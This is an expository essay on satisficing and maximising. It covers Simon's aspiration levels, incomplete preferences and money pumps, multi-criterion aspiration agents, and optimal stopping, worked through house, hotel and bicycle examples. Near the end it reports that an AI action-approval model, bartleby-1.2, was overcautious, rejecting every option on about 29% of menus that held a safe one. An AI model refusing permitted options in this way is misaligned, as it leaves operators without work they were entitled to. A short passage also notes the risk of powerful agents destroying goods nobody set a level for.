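Slote (2004), in *Two Views of Satisficing*, calls this the instrumental conception of satisficing. He describes the alternative, that satisficing can be rational in itself, as "decidedly the minority view", and leaves that debate to others. Goldman's review of the collection containing Slote's chapter was harsher. *We Are Optimizers* quotes Goldman's verdict that the weak thesis about satisficing is universally accepted but no longer news, and that the stronger one seems clearly false. *We Are Optimizers* also argues that Schmidtz and others make satisficing look like a rival to optimising only by holding optimisers to an impossible ideal, since a decision can be the best one overall without being perfect in every part.

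This criticism is partly unfair to Schmidtz, because he was explaining why sensible people stop looking. But it is right that his explanation doesn't support Slote's agent.

Tenenbaum considers an objection to the maximiser's account. A seller with a good offer seems to be permitted, but not required, to accept it, and holding out for a bit more would be just as reasonable. If one of these options has the highest expected utility, it is hard to see why the seller may choose either. The maximiser can reply that the best available rule of thumb may not distinguish between the two options, or that the seller's preferences are too imprecise to rank them. Both replies seem right for most real sales.

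### Enough singing and enough running

Tenenbaum still thinks there is a kind of satisficing that doesn't depend on maximising anything. He first rejects the general rule that we may choose any option simply because it is above a certain level. If two ice creams cost the same and are equally fattening, nobody should choose the worse one merely because it is good enough. A seller may accept $150,000 while expecting to do better by waiting, but if a buyer writes down two offers, of $150,000 and $160,000, it would be irrational to take the lower one. The general rule can't explain the difference, since $150,000 is good enough in both cases.

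A rule limited to special circumstances can explain taking less than the best, because waiting for something better involves worry and delay. But a maximiser can also count worry and delay against waiting. Tenenbaum thinks that most defences of satisficing face this dilemma, because the general rule is implausible and the restricted one fits easily into a theory of maximising.

His own account starts from aims that are vague and take a long time to achieve. Mary wants to run a marathon. She hasn't fixed a date or a finishing time, and no particular minute of training is essential. She also likes to sing, and at each moment she would rather sing for one more second than go for a run. One second makes no real difference to her training, so each choice to keep singing seems rational. But if she makes that choice every time, she will never be ready, even though she would rather run a marathon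 than sing on any number of occasions.

Tenenbaum calls this top-down irrationality. Mary's choices are irrational as a series, though none is irrational on its own. So Mary must be rationally permitted to run at times when she would prefer to sing. But she shouldn't do so every time, because then she would never sing, and singing is also one of her aims.

She needs to do enough of both. Tenenbaum argues that no amount of singing is the most she can do and still run a marathon, because another millisecond would never make a difference she could detect. Trying to sing as much as possible would therefore make her fail. She succeeds if she passes two vague minimum levels, and he thinks this would be true even of a perfectly rational agent with unlimited time to think. He applies the same reasoning to food. Always taking one more bite of something delicious will ruin a person's health, even though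 no single bite does.

Mary's case is quite different from what Slote defended, because there is no best balance of singing and running for her to identify and then reject for a worse one. When she puts down her sheet music and goes for a run, she passes up what she most prefers at that moment, but she does so for the marathon, which by Tucker's standards is a countervailing consideration.

A maximiser might deny that the seconds are harmless. Suppose Mary would be certain to finish the marathon if she gave up singing, and certain to fail if she spent a million seconds (about 278 hours) of her training time singing. Her chance of finishing must fall from 1 to 0 over those million seconds, so each second lowers it by one in a million on average. She can't detect this, but a small expected loss doesn't have to be detectable. If she could say how much she valued the marathon compared with an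 hour of singing, she could work out how long to sing.

Tenenbaum answers that Mary may have no such exchange rate and may simply want to do enough of each. The philosopher Frank Ramsey devised a way to extract an exchange rate by asking a person to choose between many hypothetical gambles. A decision theorist could ask Mary enough of these questions to produce a complete ranking. But Tenenbaum sees no guarantee that her answers would reflect anything about what she wants or matter to whether she is rational.

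In a footnote he accepts that Mary's preferences, as he describes them, are not transitive. She prefers each slightly longer stretch of singing to the one before it, yet prefers no singing at all to the longest stretch. Because no utility function can represent these preferences, critics can accuse her of incoherence but not of turning down utility.

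## Satisficing without a single scale of utility

Mary wants enough singing and enough running, and she may have only an aspiration level for each. Aspiration levels alone don't determine how much of one good would make up for losing some of another, or what a gamble over both is worth. A critic can therefore say that an agent with only aspiration levels has no coherent preferences.

Suppose a buyer is choosing among three equally priced houses and cares only about floor area and the commute.

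| House | Floor area | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|
| Farmhouse | 120 m² | 50 minutes |
| Terrace | 95 m² | 28 minutes |
| Cottage | 75 m² | 15 minutes |

Each step down the table loses space and saves time. If the buyer has no way to weigh space against time, they can't rank the three. This violates completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the buyer isn't maximising the expected value of any utility function.

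### Gaps and ties

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between two options. If the agent is indifferent, any small improvement to one option breaks the tie. Someone who doesn't mind which of two pots of ten one-dollar bills they get will take the first if it gains an eleventh. If the agent has a preferential gap, a small improvement may change nothing. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps but allows indifference.

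Having two goals doesn't by itself make an agent's preferences incomplete. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between objectives. For example, a shopper who wants both apples and oranges might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and be able to rank every other pair of bundles too.

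Choices are a poor guide to whether someone's preferences have gaps, because a person who has to pick will pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values for this reason. People who compare two alternatives for this data generally can't answer that the two are incomparable. Doubts about completeness, the axiom that any two alternatives can be compared, are much older. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory.

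An agent that only sorts houses into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones also has complete preferences. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalises Simon's two-valued pay-offs, for one dimension or several, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. If we treat these pay-offs as utilities, they rank every pair of houses, but they make the buyer indifferent between two satisfactory houses even if one is both larger and closer to work. The charge of incompleteness applies to a more ordinary buyer, who prefers more space and a shorter journey but has no rate for trading one against the other.

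### Losing five square metres

The usual way to show that a gap is irrational is a money pump. Suppose the buyer owns the farmhouse. A smaller farmhouse next door, with 115 m² and the same 50-minute journey, is plainly worse. The buyer has a gap between the cottage and each farmhouse.

A dealer offers to swap the buyer's farmhouse for the cottage. The buyer doesn't prefer the farmhouse, so it may accept. The dealer then offers to swap the cottage for the smaller farmhouse, and the buyer may accept this too, since it doesn't prefer the cottage. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with five square metres less than it started with and nothing in return. This can happen even if it knew about both offers from the beginning.

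This argument is weak because it shows only that the buyer may make both swaps. An agent with cyclic preferences wants each of the trades that ruin it, but this buyer could refuse either swap without going against any preference. Thornley proposes blocking the pump with a policy of never choosing an option that you disprefer to something you have already turned down. Under this policy, once the buyer has given up the farmhouse, it won't accept the smaller farmhouse, so it keeps the cottage.

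This policy could force an agent to act against its preferences only if every option the policy still allowed was worse than one it ruled out. The policy rules out an option because it is worse than something the agent turned down earlier. If strict preferences are transitive, everything still available in that case would be worse than something the agent turned down, and an agent that could foresee this would not have turned it down. The argument assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices.

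Gustafsson (2022) holds in *Money-Pump Arguments* that there is a compelling money pump for completeness. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. If two people own identical cottages, and one of them used to own the larger farmhouse, the principle implies that if either may rationally swap the cottage for the smaller farmhouse, so may the other. But Thornley's policy forbids the swap only to the former farmhouse owner.

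This money pump is a weak argument against preference gaps, because it doesn't seem irrational to remember what you gave up and avoid accepting something worse. But doing so limits the buyer's later choices. After swapping the farmhouse for the cottage, the buyer must refuse to trade the cottage for any worse farmhouse, much as if it ranked the cottage at least as high as the original farmhouse. The more options it turns down, the more it will behave like an agent with fewer gaps.

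### Ranking some gambles

A buyer with incomplete preferences can still rank many gambles. One way to represent such preferences is with a family of utility functions instead of one, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* does. The buyer prefers one gamble to another when every function in the family ranks it higher.

Suppose the buyer thinks saving a minute of journey time is worth between 1 and 2 m² of floor area, but can't be more exact. For any rate in that range, we can score each house by multiplying its journey time by the rate and subtracting the result from its floor area.

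| Option | Score at 1 m² per minute | Score at 2 m² per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Farmhouse | 70 | 20 |
| Terrace | 67 | 39 |
| Cottage | 60 | 45 |
| Even chance of farmhouse or cottage | 65 | 32.5 |

The order of every pair of houses reverses between the two rates, so the buyer has no ranking among the three. But the terrace beats a coin toss between the other two houses at both rates, and at every rate between them. The buyer therefore prefers the terrace to the coin toss, even though it doesn't prefer the terrace to either of the other houses.

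Other gambles are harder to compare. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the deeds to the farmhouse and which the deeds to the cottage, and someone then adds a dollar to the first. The dollar seems to make the first envelope better, because each envelope is equally likely to contain either house. But however the coin landed, the first envelope contains one house and a dollar, the second contains the other house, and adding a dollar to one house isn't enough to make it better than the other.

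*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* calls the second line of thought the Never Worse Principle: if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't prefer the other. The paper argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle, and that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences. This matters for Thornley's policy too, because his defence of it assumes transitivity.

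The buyer with a family of utility functions avoids the problem by rejecting the principle. Every function in its family gives the first envelope a slightly higher expected utility, so it prefers that envelope. Giving up the principle seems acceptable, because the first envelope offers an extra dollar with the same chances of each house.

### Simon's separate levels

Simon had rejected the demand for a complete ranking in 1955. The classical theory, he wrote, "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". He replaced the single pay-off with a list of components V₁, V₂ and so on, and gave each its own level k₁, k₂ and so on. An outcome is satisfactory if

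Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

and the rest of his rule is unchanged, so every possible outcome of an action has to pass.

Suppose the buyer wants at least 100 m² and a journey of at most 35 minutes. None of the three houses will do, because the farmhouse is too far away and the other two are too small. The buyer then lowers the level for size to 90 m². The cottage is still too small, but the terrace now meets both levels, so the buyer takes it without asking whether it is better than the farmhouse.

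If the buyer had kept the first level and allowed a journey of 50 minutes instead, it would have taken the farmhouse. The choice of which level to lower therefore settled the decision, as a rate of exchange would otherwise have done. That choice is consistent with valuing a minute at more than about 1.1 m² (the terrace is 25 m² smaller than the farmhouse and saves 22 minutes), and a critic could say that the buyer had such a rate all along. But one choice is weak evidence of a stable rate, because the buyer might lower the other level next time.

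Simon's rule also lets the buyer accept or reject gambles without ranking them. The buyer rejects an even chance of the farmhouse or the terrace, because the farmhouse is too far away, but accepts a gamble between two satisfactory houses, whatever the odds.

He thought that one rule could cover three situations in which people lack a complete ordering:

- A group has to decide together, and each component is one member's pay-off. A couple might buy the terrace because one of them insists on space and the other on a short journey.
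- One person has several values without a common denominator. Simon's example was someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige.
- An action has several possible consequences, and each component is the pay-off from one of them. The levels are then most naturally equal, and amount to a guaranteed minimum.

Economists usually handle the second case with indifference curves, which impose a complete ordering, and the third by using probabilities as weights. Simon accepted that if an organism could measure its pay-offs and the cost of finding new options in the same units, we could say how persistently it should search. But he argued that an organism generally doesn't know these costs and doesn't have "a set of weights" for comparing the components of its pay-off. How it should behave given these limits is a different question from how it might overcome them.

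This is more a defence of acting without weights than of having none. Even if it succeeds, the buyer might still choose better with a rate of exchange between minutes and square metres. Tenenbaum's claim about Mary was stronger, since he thought there might be no such rate for her to discover.

### Folding two levels into one

Armstrong thought that separate levels made no real difference. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a commenter raised the case of an agent that wants enough of several things, where maximising one could ruin its chances of having enough of another. Armstrong replied that this reduces to the case of a single utility. If the agent requires E(U₁) > N₁ and E(U₂) > N₂, we can define

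U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

and require E(U₃) > 0 instead. U₃ is the agent's surplus on whichever good it is doing worse on. (U₁ and U₂ are goodness scales here, since neither alone determines what the agent prefers.)

With levels of 90 m² and 35 minutes, the terrace has surpluses of 5 m² and 7 minutes, so its U₃ is 5. The farmhouse has 30 m² to spare but is 15 minutes too far away, so its U₃ is −15. The cottage is 15 m² too small, so its U₃ is also −15, and only the terrace passes. For options without risk, U₃ is positive exactly when both surpluses are, so the reduction doesn't change which options pass.

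Armstrong's single test can give a different result from the two original tests when applied to gambles. An even chance of the farmhouse or the cottage has an average area of 97.5 m² and an average journey of 32.5 minutes, so it passes both of the original tests. But U₃ is −15 whichever house the buyer gets, so the gamble fails the single test. In general, the expected value of the smaller surplus can't exceed either expected surplus, so anything that passes the single test also passes the two separate ones, but not the other way round. The stricter test may well be better here, because the buyer will get only one of the houses, and each fails one of the original tests.

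A more serious difficulty is that U₃ compares minutes with square metres. Suppose a lottery gives the buyer one of two new houses with equal probability. The first has 80 m² and is 15 minutes from work, and the second has 120 m² and is 20 minutes away. The first is 10 m² too small, so U₃ is −10. The second has surpluses of 30 m² and 15 minutes, so U₃ is 15. The average is 2.5, so the buyer accepts the lottery.

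If we measure the journey in hours instead of minutes, the second house has a surplus of only 0.25 hours, so its U₃ falls to 0.25. The average becomes about −4.9, and the buyer refuses the same lottery. The lottery passes the two separate tests in either unit. Armstrong's formula works only after someone has decided how many square metres count for as much as a minute, and Simon said the agent doesn't have that rate.

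### What separate levels cost

Someone booking a hotel for a conference wants a room for less than $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. Thorstad (2022) uses this example in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* to describe three weaknesses of satisficing with a separate aspiration level for each attribute.

First, an amount matters only for whether it meets the threshold. A room for $149 and a room for $1 both pass the price test, so they count as equally good on price. Second, goods for which the agent has set no level, such as a rewards programme, don't count. Third, doing well on one dimension can't make up for falling short on another. The traveller rejects a room without breakfast even if the money saved would buy the best breakfast in town.

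Together these can lead the traveller to a choice they would regret, such as passing up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and booking a barely satisfactory one for almost $150. Thorstad thinks we should assess how someone decides separately from what they end up doing, so he doesn't conclude that satisficing is irrational. It may be a sensible way to choose a hotel, given the time and effort it saves, even if it sometimes leads to the wrong room.

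The first weakness is the easiest to repair. A traveller who sees two rooms that differ only in price can take the cheaper one, just as Simon's house seller takes the higher of two offers. The third weakness is a clear mistake in the breakfast case, because breakfast has a price and the traveller could use it to weigh breakfast against the cost of the room. It is less clearly a mistake when the things being compared have no common measure like money, as when someone refuses a higher salary for work they find shameful.

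The second weakness worries people who think about powerful artificial agents, because such an agent might destroy something that nobody thought to set a level for. Armstrong's commenter hoped that setting many levels would give some protection. The commenter's reasoning was that people care about hundreds or thousands of things, and these tend to depend on one another, so an agent that had to provide enough of a large share of them might find it hard to ruin the rest. Armstrong agreed that it was sensible to combine all the utilities, but not to make a satisficer from the combination.

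### Benefits that outweigh costs

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, drop aspiration levels altogether. They object that Simon's levels are arbitrary, and that setting a good one is hard without first finding the best option, which satisficing was meant to avoid. They instead call an option good enough when its benefits at least make up for its drawbacks.

Their agent scores every option twice. Selectability, pS, measures how well an option achieves the agent's purpose, and rejectability, pR, measures how much of its resources the option would consume. Each set of scores adds up to 1 across all the options. An option u is good enough if

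pS(u) ≥ b × pR(u)

where b, the "boldness", says how much weight the agent gives to saving resources. A second test removes any option that another beats on one measure without losing on the other. This would eliminate the smaller farmhouse, and the $149 room if the same room were available for $1.

For our buyer, suppose selectability is a house's share of the total floor area and rejectability is its share of the total journey time.

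| House | Selectability | Rejectability | Good enough at b = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmhouse | 0.41 | 0.54 | No |
| Terrace | 0.33 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Cottage | 0.26 | 0.16 | Yes |

The buyer can choose either the terrace or the cottage, and would have to lower b to about 0.77 before the farmhouse passed. At least one option always passes when b is 1 or less, because both sets of scores add up to 1 and so rejectability can't be higher than selectability for every option.

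The same device can measure compromise between agents. In one of Stirling and colleagues' examples, when b is 1, no pair of choices is good enough both for two agents jointly and for each of them separately. Lowering b to 0.933 yields such a pair, and the size of the reduction shows how far the agents had to relax their standards.

This is a neat alternative to fixed levels, but it still needs a common scale. Stirling and colleagues require gains and losses to be in "commensurable units", and the scoring converts them to such units. The three houses have 290 m² of space and 93 minutes of travel in total, or about 3.1 m² per minute. At b = 1, a house passes if it offers at least that much space for each minute of travel.

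The required rate also depends on which houses are for sale. If a 300 m² mansion an hour away came on the market, the required rate would rise to about 3.9 m² per minute. The terrace, which offers 3.4, would no longer be good enough, though nothing about it had changed. This is odd, because the test is supposed to compare an option's benefits only with its own costs.

### Keeping expected totals inside a set

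*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a design that keeps its criteria separate throughout. The agent works in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities. Each step can add to or subtract from several running totals, such as apples bought and money spent. The user specifies an aspiration set of acceptable totals, and the agent has to act so that its expected totals fall inside it.

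The basic method is easiest to see with one total. In *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a household robot has to buy 2.5 apples on average. It can take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of reaching the market before the market closes. Once there, it can buy one or two packs of three. Taking the bus gives an expected total between 2 apples (if it buys one pack when it arrives in time) and 4 (if it buys two). The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4.

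If the robot reaches the market, it can get between 3 and 6 apples, so it moves its target to 3.75, a quarter of the way along this new range. It meets the new target by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, it gets nothing. Overall, it gets an average of 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples, as required.

With two totals, triangles take the place of these ranges, and the agent proceeds as follows:

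1. It finds three reference policies, or ways of acting throughout the task, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle that overlaps the aspiration set. It works out corresponding triangles for every state and action.
2. In its current state, it picks one candidate action freely. It also picks a candidate for each corner, from the actions whose triangles lie between the aspiration set and that corner.
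3. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the copy fits inside that action's triangle.
4. It finds probabilities for the candidates that make the copies average out to something inside the original set, with as much probability as possible on the action it picked freely.
5. It draws an action at random with these probabilities, carries it out, fits the set to the new state in the same way, and returns to step 2 until the task is over.

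Suppose the aspiration is 6 to 8 apples for at most €6, and there is only one decision to make. The robot can stay at home, buy 12 apples at the market for €6, or buy 6 apples at an expensive shop for €12. These three actions are the corners of the triangle. If the robot's free choice is the shop, it can go there with a probability of at most one third, with one third each for the market and staying at home. On average it then gets 6 apples for €6.

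The averages are acceptable, but on every trip the robot comes home with too many apples, has spent too much, or has nothing. This is the threshold satisficer's weakness in two dimensions. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variation in the totals low. For example, if the robot could also order 7 apples for €5, it could make that its free choice every time.

Another remedy is to use probabilities as the criteria. The user might ask for at least a 95% chance of having enough apples and at most a 1% chance of breaking anything. An agent with these criteria wouldn't accept a one-in-a-million chance of a billion apples, even if the average number of apples was high.

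The agent never adds apples to euros. The user sets any trade-off by choosing the shape of the aspiration set. For example, a user can specify a set that allows any mix of apples and oranges, as long as there are ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each. The guarantee doesn't depend on the units, so it would still hold if the fruit were priced in cents. Units do matter in the search for reference policies and in some of the optional criteria for choosing actions, such as low variance.

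This is a good answer to the claim that an agent needs a single scale to cope with gambles. The agent can tell whether a gamble is acceptable, and can plan many steps ahead, without ranking all the gambles it might face. It needs an accurate model of its surroundings, an aspiration it can achieve, and a number for each criterion. But it can't tell the user which of two acceptable results is better.

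### Floors and refusals

Recent work on language models uses separate levels for practical reasons. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that a model's answers need only reach a threshold on secondary objectives such as harmlessness, instead of scoring as high as possible on every one. In one test, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers that scored above −12 on a measure of harmlessness to be harmless. The other 10% cleared that level but were still judged harmful, so the approach depends heavily on how accurate the measure is.

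*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies Selten's theory to a small model that approves or rejects the actions of AI agents. It starts with the problem of a model that has no instructions for weighing its goals. Suppose the organisation puts keeping a service running first in half of the training examples and security first in the other half, and the model's input doesn't show which. The prediction that minimises the model's errors is then the average, which gives the action preferred under each priority a probability of 50%.

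Their model, bartleby-1.2, receives a level for each goal, an order of urgency, and the goal whose level it should lower first when no option meets all the levels. This settles in advance the question that Simon left to the house buyer. Each goal also has a floor below which its level can't fall. If every option breaks some floor, the model rejects them all. For example, it should reject both options if an agent short of disk space proposes either to wipe a live database or to crack the system's passwords.

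The results are mixed. Bartleby-1.2 rejected all 80 menus on which every option was unacceptable, but so did a simpler model without Selten's theory that had "none of these" as an extra option. The simpler model never changed its answer when the operator changed the floors or priorities. In one set of 48 tests with changed floors, bartleby-1.2 answered 24 correctly, twice as many as a model that read the same policy as text. Bartleby-1.2 was also overcautious, refusing every option on about 29% of the menus that contained a safe one.

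A house buyer could use floors in the same way. Suppose the buyer will never accept less than 85 m² or more than 40 minutes, and has decided to give up space first. The buyer lowers the aspiration level for space from 100 m² to 90 and takes the terrace. If the terrace has already been sold, only the farmhouse and the cottage are left, and each breaks a floor. The buyer rejects both and keeps renting, without deciding which is worse.

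## Whether a stopping rule differs from optimizing with search costs

The buyer who keeps renting has to spend more time and money looking at houses. Once we count those costs, stopping at a good-enough house may be the best thing to do. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, connect this objection with the economist George Stigler, who wrote about the costs of search in 1961. If a person's utility includes the cost of working out what to do, satisficing becomes the ordinary problem of maximising utility. They suggest this may be one reason economists were slow to take up Simon's ideas.

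### Writing "good enough" as a maximum

One argument that the difference is only a matter of style doesn't even need search costs. Take any set A of options that an agent would accept. The indicator function of A is

I(x) = 1 if x is in A, and 0 if it is not

If A isn't empty, an option maximises I exactly when it belongs to A, so "choose something acceptable" and "choose something that maximises I" are the same instruction. If the paperclip agent needs at least 9 paperclips, I is 1 for S (9 paperclips) and T (12), and 0 for M (8). Whether the agent maximises I or accepts anything with at least 9, it may take S or T.

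The equivalence is correct but proves little, because A can be any set. An agent that always picks the worst option also maximises an indicator function, the one that assigns 1 to that option. The indicator function I records the agent's decisions without explaining them, as does the forum poster's function that rewards an agent for doing what a satisficer would have done.

It also leaves out the preference for more money that makes Simon's house seller take the higher of two good offers made on the same day. An agent that cared only about I would have no reason to prefer either offer.

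The function becomes more informative if we treat it as the agent's real utility, which makes it a step utility. Suppose each look at a new option has a small search cost, measured in units of utility. Once the agent holds an option worth 1, it stops, however small the search cost, because nothing it could find would be worth more. Until then, another look is worthwhile if the chance of finding an acceptable option is greater than the search cost. This agent searches much as Simon's does. The two differ when acceptable options become too rare to be worth looking for, because the agent with step utility gives up, while Simon's agent lowers its aspiration level.

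### The best place to stop

Even someone who always wants more money can have a good reason to stop at a fixed level. Suppose you are selling a bicycle and want as much money as possible on average. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Each offer costs you $2 to get, and you can still accept any earlier one.

Say the best offer so far is r. The next offer has a probability of (100 − r)/100 of beating it, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is therefore

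(100 − r)/100 × (100 − r)/2 = (100 − r)²/200

You should pay for another offer if this is more than $2, and stop if it is less. The two are equal when

(100 − r)²/200 = 2

so (100 − r)² = 400, and r = 80. With $70 in hand, another offer would add $4.50 on average, so you should get one. With $90 in hand, it would add only 50 cents, so you should stop. The reservation value is $80, the level at which accepting an offer is worth exactly as much as searching on.

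This calculation looks only one offer ahead, but it also gives the right rule for longer searches. Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing*, shows this by working backwards from the end. If one offer remains, you should get it if your best so far is below $80. Now suppose two remain. If your best is below $80, you should get at least one more, because even a single offer is worth its cost. If your best is above $80, you would stop after the next offer whatever it was, since your best can't fall. So you are deciding about a single offer, and it isn't worth $2. The same reasoning works for any finite number of remaining offers.

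The best policy is therefore to take the first offer of at least $80, and to go back to the highest offer if none reaches that amount. Dean remarks that this "sounds exactly like satisficing".

If there is no limit to the number of offers, you can also compare $80 with other levels directly. One offer in five is at least $80, so you will need five on average, at a cost of $10. The offer you accept will average $90, which leaves $80 after search costs.

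| Lowest offer you accept | Average number of offers | Average price | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | $50 | $48 |
| $60 | 2.5 | $80 | $75 |
| $70 | 3.3 | $85 | $78.33 |
| $80 | 5 | $90 | $80 |
| $90 | 10 | $95 | $75 |
| $98 | 50 | $99 | −$1 |

Any aspiration level between $60 and $90 leaves the seller at most $5 worse off than the best level. A seller who guesses a sensible level therefore does almost as well as one who calculates it, which helps to explain how people could get by without the calculation. Mistakes are much more expensive near the top of the range, where the search can cost as much as the bicycle sells for.

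Dean describes how the best level depends on the circumstances. It falls if searching costs more, so at $8 an offer the best level is $60. It rises by $10 if every offer rises by $10. It also rises with the spread of offers, because a wider spread means more very good offers to find. If offers ranged only from $25 to $75, with the same average of $50, the best level at the original search cost would be about $61. The number of options left makes no difference.

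### Simon's optimal seller

Simon himself derived an optimal aspiration level six years before Stigler's paper. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, someone selling a house sets an acceptance price each day, takes the highest offer above it, and otherwise waits for the next day. The best acceptance price for any day equals the expected sale price from waiting until the next day and setting the best prices from then on. If the house is certain to sell by some day, the seller can calculate these prices by working backwards from that day.

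Suppose there is one free offer a day, again between 0 and 100, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, and gets 50 on average. On the second day, the seller should therefore accept 50 or more. This gives an even chance of selling at an average of 75 or waiting for an average of 50, so reaching the second day is worth 62.5. On the first day, the seller should therefore accept 62.5 or more.

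The lowest price the seller should accept falls from 62.5 to 50 to 0 over the three days, even though the seller has learned nothing about the market. So someone who lowers their standards over time may still be optimising.

Artinger and colleagues observe that the optimal policy in later search models often takes the form of an aspiration level. If "satisficing" meant only stopping at the first option above some level, a maximiser that accounts for search costs would often be a satisficer.

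### Different information and different reasons

As Simon pointed out, a seller needs "virtually complete information" about future offers to find the best acceptance price. The bicycle seller's $80 depends on that information. If offers ran from $0 to $70, a seller who insisted on $80 would never sell, and the best acceptance price would be about $53. If they ran from $0 to $200, the best acceptance price would be about $172. Using it would leave the seller with about $172 on average after costs, compared with about $137 from insisting on at least $80.

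Simon's ordinary seller adjusts the price with experience. This corrects the first mistake but not the second, because the search ends as soon as an offer above $80 arrives.

Some optimal aspiration levels require less information. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer can tell only how each candidate ranks against earlier ones, and wants to maximize the chance of hiring the best. According to Artinger and colleagues, the optimal policy is to interview the first 37% of candidates without hiring anyone, then hire the first who is better than all of them. With 100 candidates, the best of the first 37 sets the aspiration level. The employer needs to know in advance how many candidates there are, but not how good they tend to be.

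This policy is optimal for an odd goal, since hiring the second-best candidate counts as a complete failure. Artinger and colleagues report that other goals, such as hiring someone as good as possible on average, call for a shorter search. Still, the example weakens any general claim that an optimal level requires knowledge a satisficer lacks. Simon's point holds when a person lacks the information their problem requires, which is probably common among house sellers.

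In a footnote, Schmidtz compares the satisficer with the "subtle" optimiser, who counts the cost of searching. This optimiser stops when the probability of finding something better, multiplied by the benefit of finding it, is less than the cost of looking further. Schmidtz concludes that even if the two stop at the same point, they do so "for different reasons and require different information".

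The satisficer and the optimiser would both stop searching at an offer of $82 for the bicycle. The satisficer needs to know only that the offer is at least $80, while the optimiser needs to know that another offer would add $1.62 on average and cost $2.

The reasons behind a stopping point affect behaviour when circumstances change, though an economist might answer that only the stopping point matters. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic as long as it predicts well, so we could treat both sellers as if they had done the calculation. But if the cost of getting an offer rises to $8, the optimiser's level falls to $60 at once, while the satisficer's stays at $80 until experience leads the satisficer to change it. Faced with an offer of $65, the optimiser now sells, and the satisficer pays for another offer.

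A defender of optimising could go further and say that the satisficer chose the $80 level optimally, given how hard it would have been to calculate a better one. An example from Schmidtz makes this look strained. To find the best point at which to stop trying new brands of toothpaste, we would need to know things such as the probability of finding a better brand, and learning them may not be worth the effort for toothpaste. We could count that effort as another search cost, but deciding whether to make the effort would also take effort. Eventually a person has to stop calculating without having calculated that this is the best time to stop.

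Simon was more conciliatory. He thought that people might have a hierarchy of rational mechanisms, in which they choose within certain limits and also adjust those limits sensibly. He said that this view of rationality and that of a more complete model were not opposed. He wanted theorists to make clear which level of the hierarchy they were describing.

### What final choices can reveal

Suppose an observer sees only a person's final choice among four flats. If the person viewed all four, they would score Ash 60, Birch 85, Cedar 90 and Dogwood 70. They always view flats in alphabetical order and take the first that scores at least 80. If none does, they go back to the best.

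The observer watches this person choose from every possible combination of flats. The person takes Birch whenever it is available, Cedar if Birch isn't, and Dogwood over Ash if neither Birch nor Cedar is. These choices fit a maximiser who ranks the flats Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Ash, so the observer will wrongly conclude that the person prefers Birch to Cedar. Dean shows more generally that satisficing with a fixed search order predicts the same choices as maximising utility.

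If the order changes from one occasion to the next and the observer can't see it, the person sometimes takes Birch and sometimes Cedar when both are available. They never take Dogwood while either is available. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, describe the general pattern: if the search order is random, choice is random among options above the level and predictable among options below it. A capped maximiser that is indifferent among all flats scoring 80 or more and breaks ties at random would choose the same way.

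An observer who doesn't know the aspiration level is in an even worse position, because any set of choices, however erratic, fits a person who finds everything good enough and takes whatever they see first. Correct predictions don't support a theory that allows every outcome. Giarlotta and Petralia describe a measure that Selten proposed in 1991. One version takes the share of predictions a theory gets right and subtracts the share of possible outcomes it allows. Satisficing scores 100% on both when the search order changes and the observer can't see it, so its overall score is 0.

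Economists can make the theory testable by assuming more about how people search. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) mentions Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant's 2006 model of choice from lists, in which a person goes through the options in a particular order. If we know the order, we can change it and see whether the choice changes. Putting Cedar before Birch would make our flat hunter switch to Cedar, while someone who looked at every flat and took the best would choose Cedar either way. But an optimal searcher with a reservation value of 80 would switch too, so a switch would show only that the person doesn't look at every flat.

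The philosopher Robert van Rooij has argued that satisficing produces a different pattern of preferences. As Artinger and colleagues describe his 2011 account, an agent that can't distinguish between options above its aspiration level has preferences that form a semiorder. In a semiorder, an agent may be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but still prefer A to C. The usual explanation is that some differences are too small to notice.

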